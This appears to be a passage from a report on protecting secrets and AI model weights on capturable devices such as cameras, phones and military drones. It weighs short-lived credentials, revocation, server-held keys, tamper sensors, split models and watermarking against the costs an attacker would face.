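The easiest way to protect a secret is to keep it off the device. For example, a device needs only a public key to check updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, reports that Unitree instead encrypted its robots' firmware updates in a way that left the necessary key material within an attacker's reach. An attacker with that material could alter an update, and the robot would trust it. When the entry appeared, nobody had publicly documented a way to deliver such an update to a robot.

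A camera can protect its recordings by encrypting each ten-minute file with a new random key, encrypting that key to the owner's public key, and then deleting the unencrypted key. A thief who takes the camera can read at most the file it is recording, because only the owner has the private key needed to recover the keys to earlier files.

The camera can't read its earlier recordings either, so it can't search yesterday's pictures for a face or play them back on its own screen. The method also can't protect a model's weights, since the device has to read them every time it runs the model.

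### Credentials that expire

A device needs a private key to prove its identity to a service, but the key doesn't have to stay valid for long. Google announced on its developers' blog that Android phones would stop receiving private attestation keys in the factory (Google, 2022). The change was optional in Android 12, and Google planned to require it from Android 13.

Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes how a phone gets certificates for its attestation keys. Each phone has its own device secret, and Google's server knows the matching public key. The phone's protected hardware generates fresh attestation keys and signs a certificate request with the device secret. The server checks the request and returns short-lived certificates, so the phone currently has to replace its keys every 14 days.

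Suppose the $500 in the earlier example is what a forger could earn in a year with one phone's attestation key. If the key expired after 14 days, the forger could earn only about $19 from it. But an attacker who extracts the device secret can request new certificates until Google notices and stops issuing them. Expiry therefore reduces the value of the keys the phone uses every day, but the device secret still needs strong hardware to protect it.

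The new scheme also has each phone use a different attestation key for each app, replacing the keys that large batches of phones shared to protect their owners' privacy. Google says its server doesn't keep records that link the new keys to users, but users can't verify this.

The main drawback is that devices must contact a server regularly. A phone usually goes online within two weeks, but a sensor on a ship or a drone in a warehouse may not, and services will reject its certificates once they expire. Longer certificate lifetimes would help these devices but would also give a thief more time.

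### Revocation and its victims

Revocation can end a credential before it expires. In an example from ENISA's rulebook, an online system deactivates a card's individual keys within days of its owner reporting the loss, so an attack that takes a week has no practical use. If the card also holds system-wide keys, even a year-long attack can be worthwhile.

A-SIT Plus, which develops software for checking attestations, reports in *Leaked Keyboxes* that some manufacturers stored Android attestation keys on phones without encrypting them, against Google's rules. People copied the keys and sold them to others who wanted a modified phone to pass as an unmodified one. People who modify phones report that Google often revoked traded keys within days to a couple of weeks. Many sellers offered keys that Google had already revoked.

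A-SIT Plus thinks these keys are of little use for large-scale fraud, because a criminal would need a steady supply of them and extra servers, and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to someone who wants one modified phone to run a banking app for a while. Its figures on how long keys last come from online communities, so they are a rough guide, but they fit the cost test. Quick revocation reduces V enough to drive away the buyers who would pay most.

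Revoking a shared key can be expensive because it also cuts off honest owners. If each of 100,000 owners cost the manufacturer $10 in support, an assumed figure, a single revocation would cost $1 million. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to delay, and the thief can use the key until it is revoked.

A device without a connection can't receive a revocation. Bondar reports that captured Russian V2U attack drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. If the drones have no other link, their builders can't send them a key, or an order to erase one, after launch.

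### Keys that arrive at start-up

A device can also keep its storage key on a server. When the device starts, it sends the server an attestation. The server checks the device's software and identity, and whether anyone has reported it stolen. If the checks pass, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection, and the device keeps it in memory until it loses power.

Fetching the decryption key from a server at each startup works well against a thief who steals a camera that is switched off. The camera's storage holds only ciphertext, and the thief has to connect the camera to a network to request the key. The owner learns from the request that someone has switched the camera on and gets some indication of where. The server can require a person's approval for any unscheduled restart.

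However, the camera can't start without a connection. After a power cut in one district, hundreds of cameras may request their keys at once, while the local network equipment is still restarting. An attacker who disables the server can keep the whole fleet from starting.

An attacker who seizes a running device also gets the key in its memory. The server can limit the damage by sending a key that expires after an hour, but the device has to delete the old key, and an attacker who controls the device's software can prevent that.

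A server may also send keys to a device that presents a forged attestation. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, relies on attestation to decide which machines to trust. Chuang and colleagues tested it and showed that a dishonest operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets.

### Memory that forgets

A device that has to start without a network can keep its key in a small battery-backed memory, which, unlike fuses, loses its contents without power. IBM's 4758, a security module for banks' computers from the late 1990s, used such memory inside a case with tamper sensors and erased its secrets if the sensors detected drilling, extreme temperatures or a failing battery. The sensors have to detect cold because a chilled memory chip keeps its contents longer after losing power.

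Designers usually wrap the electronics in a mesh of very thin conducting tracks to detect drilling. A small circuit measures the mesh continuously, and a cut or a short circuit changes the reading. Light sensors can detect an open case. Either kind of sensor can trigger zeroization.

Erasing one key makes all the data it protects unreadable, which is how remote wipe works on Apple devices. According to Google's 2026 paper, a phone's secure element does the same during a factory reset by replacing the master key that protects its other keys. A robot could make gigabytes of stored weights unreadable by overwriting a 32-byte key, but it would also have to clear the decrypted copy in its working memory or cut the power.

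Tamper sensors protect only the parts their designer thought to cover. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two certified payment terminals with tamper sensors. Using simple tools, they reached an unprotected connection and could record card details and PINs without setting off the sensors. An attacker who has the device can also leave the case closed and query the model through the device's normal connections, or measure its emissions from outside.

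False alarms, which make a device erase its keys by mistake, are the largest running cost on devices that get bumped, heated and frozen. Suppose 10,000 street cameras each have a 0.5% chance per year of a false alarm. The owner would have to send a technician to about 50 cameras a year, which at $200 a visit costs $10,000. A vandal with a drill can also disable a camera by making it erase its keys. In a car or robot, the designer has to make sure erasing secrets never switches off the brakes.

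The battery that preserves the key also needs replacing. If it runs flat in a warehouse, the device loses its key and has to go back to the maker. Relying on a battery may be acceptable for a drone that its crew prepares before each flight, because they can load a key that lasts for one mission. A crash that cuts the power then erases the key, but a drone that lands intact with its battery connected keeps it.

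| Method | Without a network | If a captor seizes the device running |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys only | Works | Earlier recordings stay secret; he may be able to read new ones |
| Unique key per device | Works | He can use this device's key but no other |
| Short-lived credentials | Stop working when they expire | He can use them until they expire |
| Key from a server | The device can't start | The key is already in memory |
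| Key in powered memory | Works until the battery is empty | The key remains while the power stays on |
| Sensors and zeroization | Work | Erase the key if he triggers a sensor |
| Revocation | Doesn't reach the device | Services refuse the device once someone reports it and they check the list |

### Keeping the model on a server

The surest way to prevent an attacker from extracting model weights from a captured device is to keep the weights on a server. The device sends an image or question to the server and receives the answer. The attacker can still use the device's credential to query the model, but the server can count the queries and cut off access.

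Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provides for "cloud-only deployment" and keeps its models off edge devices. OpenAI says this is meant to prevent its models from directing autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board to make decisions without a connection. It also means that someone who shoots down a drone won't find OpenAI's weights in it.

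When the model runs on a server, users lose the privacy and speed of a local model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that rules in health care and finance often restrict sending data to outside servers. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres while it waits 100 milliseconds for an answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *Onboard AI* that some applications have to run their models on board, even though these models are often worse than the best ones in data centres.

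*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the AI-governance research organisation GovAI, examines this choice for military drones. The most capable models need more memory and power than a small drone can carry, so the drone has to reach them over a radio link that an enemy can jam or exploit. A smaller model can run on the drone but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two. They would first get advanced autonomy from computers outside the drone and from a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones carry limited models.

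GovAI estimates that, if current trends continue, models as capable as today's best will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. The estimate covers only size, and GovAI says the models would also have to become faster and better at flying drones. If the estimate is right, cheap devices that enemies regularly capture could carry much more capable models than they do now. By then, though, better models may exist, which would make these less valuable to a thief.

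GovAI also says that American AI companies may be unwilling to let their models run in combat zones because someone could steal the weights. Drone builders can instead use open-weight models, which leave no reason to extract the base model because it is already public. Only the builder's additional training, the maps and the mission data remain secret. But an opponent can download the base model and look for its weaknesses before capturing a drone. GovAI instead objects that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the American military would have to choose between them and possibly weaker American ones.

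### Splitting the model

One compromise is to split the model, so that the device runs the first layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. In 2017 Kang and colleagues built Neurosurgeon, a system that chose the split point automatically to save time or battery power. Splitting a model also leaves only part of the weights on the device, though they didn't design Neurosurgeon for secrecy.

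Where a network is split affects both how much data the device must send and how many weights it holds. VGG-16, an older image classifier, takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, and its first layer turns them into 3.2 million. Splitting there would increase the data to send about twentyfold. Splitting after the last of its filter layers would save bandwidth, because only 25,088 numbers remain. The device would then hold about 15 million of the network's 138 million weights, or 11%.

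Those 11% are disproportionately valuable because they turn a picture into useful features, while the server's part mostly sorts those features into categories. A captor who extracted the device's layers could train new final layers on his own pictures, much as Qaiss and colleagues did with the early layers they had recovered.

Splitting a model between the device and a server also protects privacy less than it appears to. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to reconstruct pictures from the kind of intermediate values the device sends, and many of the results were recognisable. A split model needs a connection for every answer, so jamming stops it, as it would a model that runs entirely on a server.

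### Small models and frequent replacement

A maker can reduce the value of the weights by deploying a model that does only one job. A network that tells cars from lorries at one junction costs little to train and is of little use elsewhere. A general language model on the same camera could describe many kinds of scenes, but its weights would be worth stealing for many other purposes.

Many drones already run narrow models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones whose models perform tasks they were trained for in advance, such as locking on to a target. These models need retraining for new or complex environments. A captured model may therefore stop being useful when the front moves or the season changes, though its captor can still learn what it recognises and how to fool it. However, a drone with a narrow model handles unexpected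 situations badly.

Frequently replacing a model can make a stolen copy outdated, but this depends on how long extraction takes. The attack on the Titan key took more than four months to develop but only about 16 hours to repeat. If an attack on a camera followed the same pattern, monthly updates would protect the model while the attacker was developing the method. Afterwards, the attacker could extract each new model within a day of its release, because updates change the weights but not the chip.

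Old weights also keep working after they are replaced. A fraudulent-message detector loses value when fraudsters change their wording, but last month's language model writes almost as well as this month's. Frequent replacement therefore suits fraud detectors much better than language models, and each new version requires training, testing and a download to every device.

### Marking copies to trace a leak

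A maker that can't prevent a leak may still be able to find out which device it came from. It can choose 20 groups of weights that hardly affect the results and shift each group slightly up or down. The pattern of shifts is a 20-bit serial number, enough to distinguish about a million copies. If a copy appears on the internet, the maker can compare it with the original to read the number.

An attacker with two devices can compare their weights, see where they differ and average the differences. In 1995 Boneh and Shaw designed longer codes to counter this, which identify at least one of the devices involved with high probability. They assumed that the attacker can alter only the marks found by comparison. Tardos shortened the codes in 2003. By his formula, a code needs about 19,000 bits to withstand three combined copies and keep the chance of wrongly identifying any particular device below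 one in a billion. A model with millions of weights has room for that, but an attacker might also weaken the marks by training the model further.

Every device then needs slightly different weights. The maker can avoid preparing a complete file for each device by leaving the marked weights out of the common file and sending them separately.

Tracing adds a possible penalty to the attacker's costs. If q is the chance that someone identifies him and P is the penalty, extraction pays only if V > F + c + qP. This may deter an employee or a business customer who signed a contract. It does little to deter a thief, because the mark in a stolen camera leads to the person he stole it from. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter an enemy army. The maker also has to obtain the leaked weights to read the mark, and a competitor who runs the model on a private server won't provide them. A functional copy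 trained on the model's answers wouldn't contain these marks.

### Whether an offline device can be worthless to a thief

One view is that a device that works offline always contains something of value, because it has to hold whatever it needs to do its job, and anyone who copies all of that can do the same job. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that military systems that depend on a communications link collapse when the enemy cuts it, and wants machines that perceive and decide for themselves. If armed forces follow this advice, they will put more capable models in the devices most likely to be captured. Even secret-free hardware, which can prove its identity without a stored key, doesn't help a device that has to decrypt its own model.

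On the opposing view, some value remains, and what matters is whether it is enough to pay for the extraction. A camera with its own key, 14-day credentials and recordings that only its owner can decrypt offers a thief very little besides its model. In the invented example, the attack would pay only if the model were worth more than about $205,000. A classifier for one junction is probably worth less, but Sun and colleagues estimated $772,040 for a face-recognition model.

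The second view is convincing for credentials because they are only valuable while other people accept them, and a service can refuse a stolen key. Weights work wherever someone copies them, so their maker can't make them useless after a theft. The first view is therefore stronger for a language model that cost millions, and only better hardware or running the model on a server would change that. The secure weight module is an attempt at better hardware. It is less clear which view fits military secrets. A drone's route may be worthless a day after the flight, but an army may go to great lengths to learn how the enemy's drones choose targets.

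The $205,000 limit can also fall to little more than c if someone publishes the method, and extracting a $6,000 model then becomes worthwhile. GovAI notes that Nvidia's Jetson modules are the most widely used chips for AI on drones, including in China and Russia, so people with no interest in a particular camera may develop the attack that exposes it. The maker could then stop sending new models to the affected hardware, but its customers' cameras would no longer improve, and a thief could still extract the model already on them.
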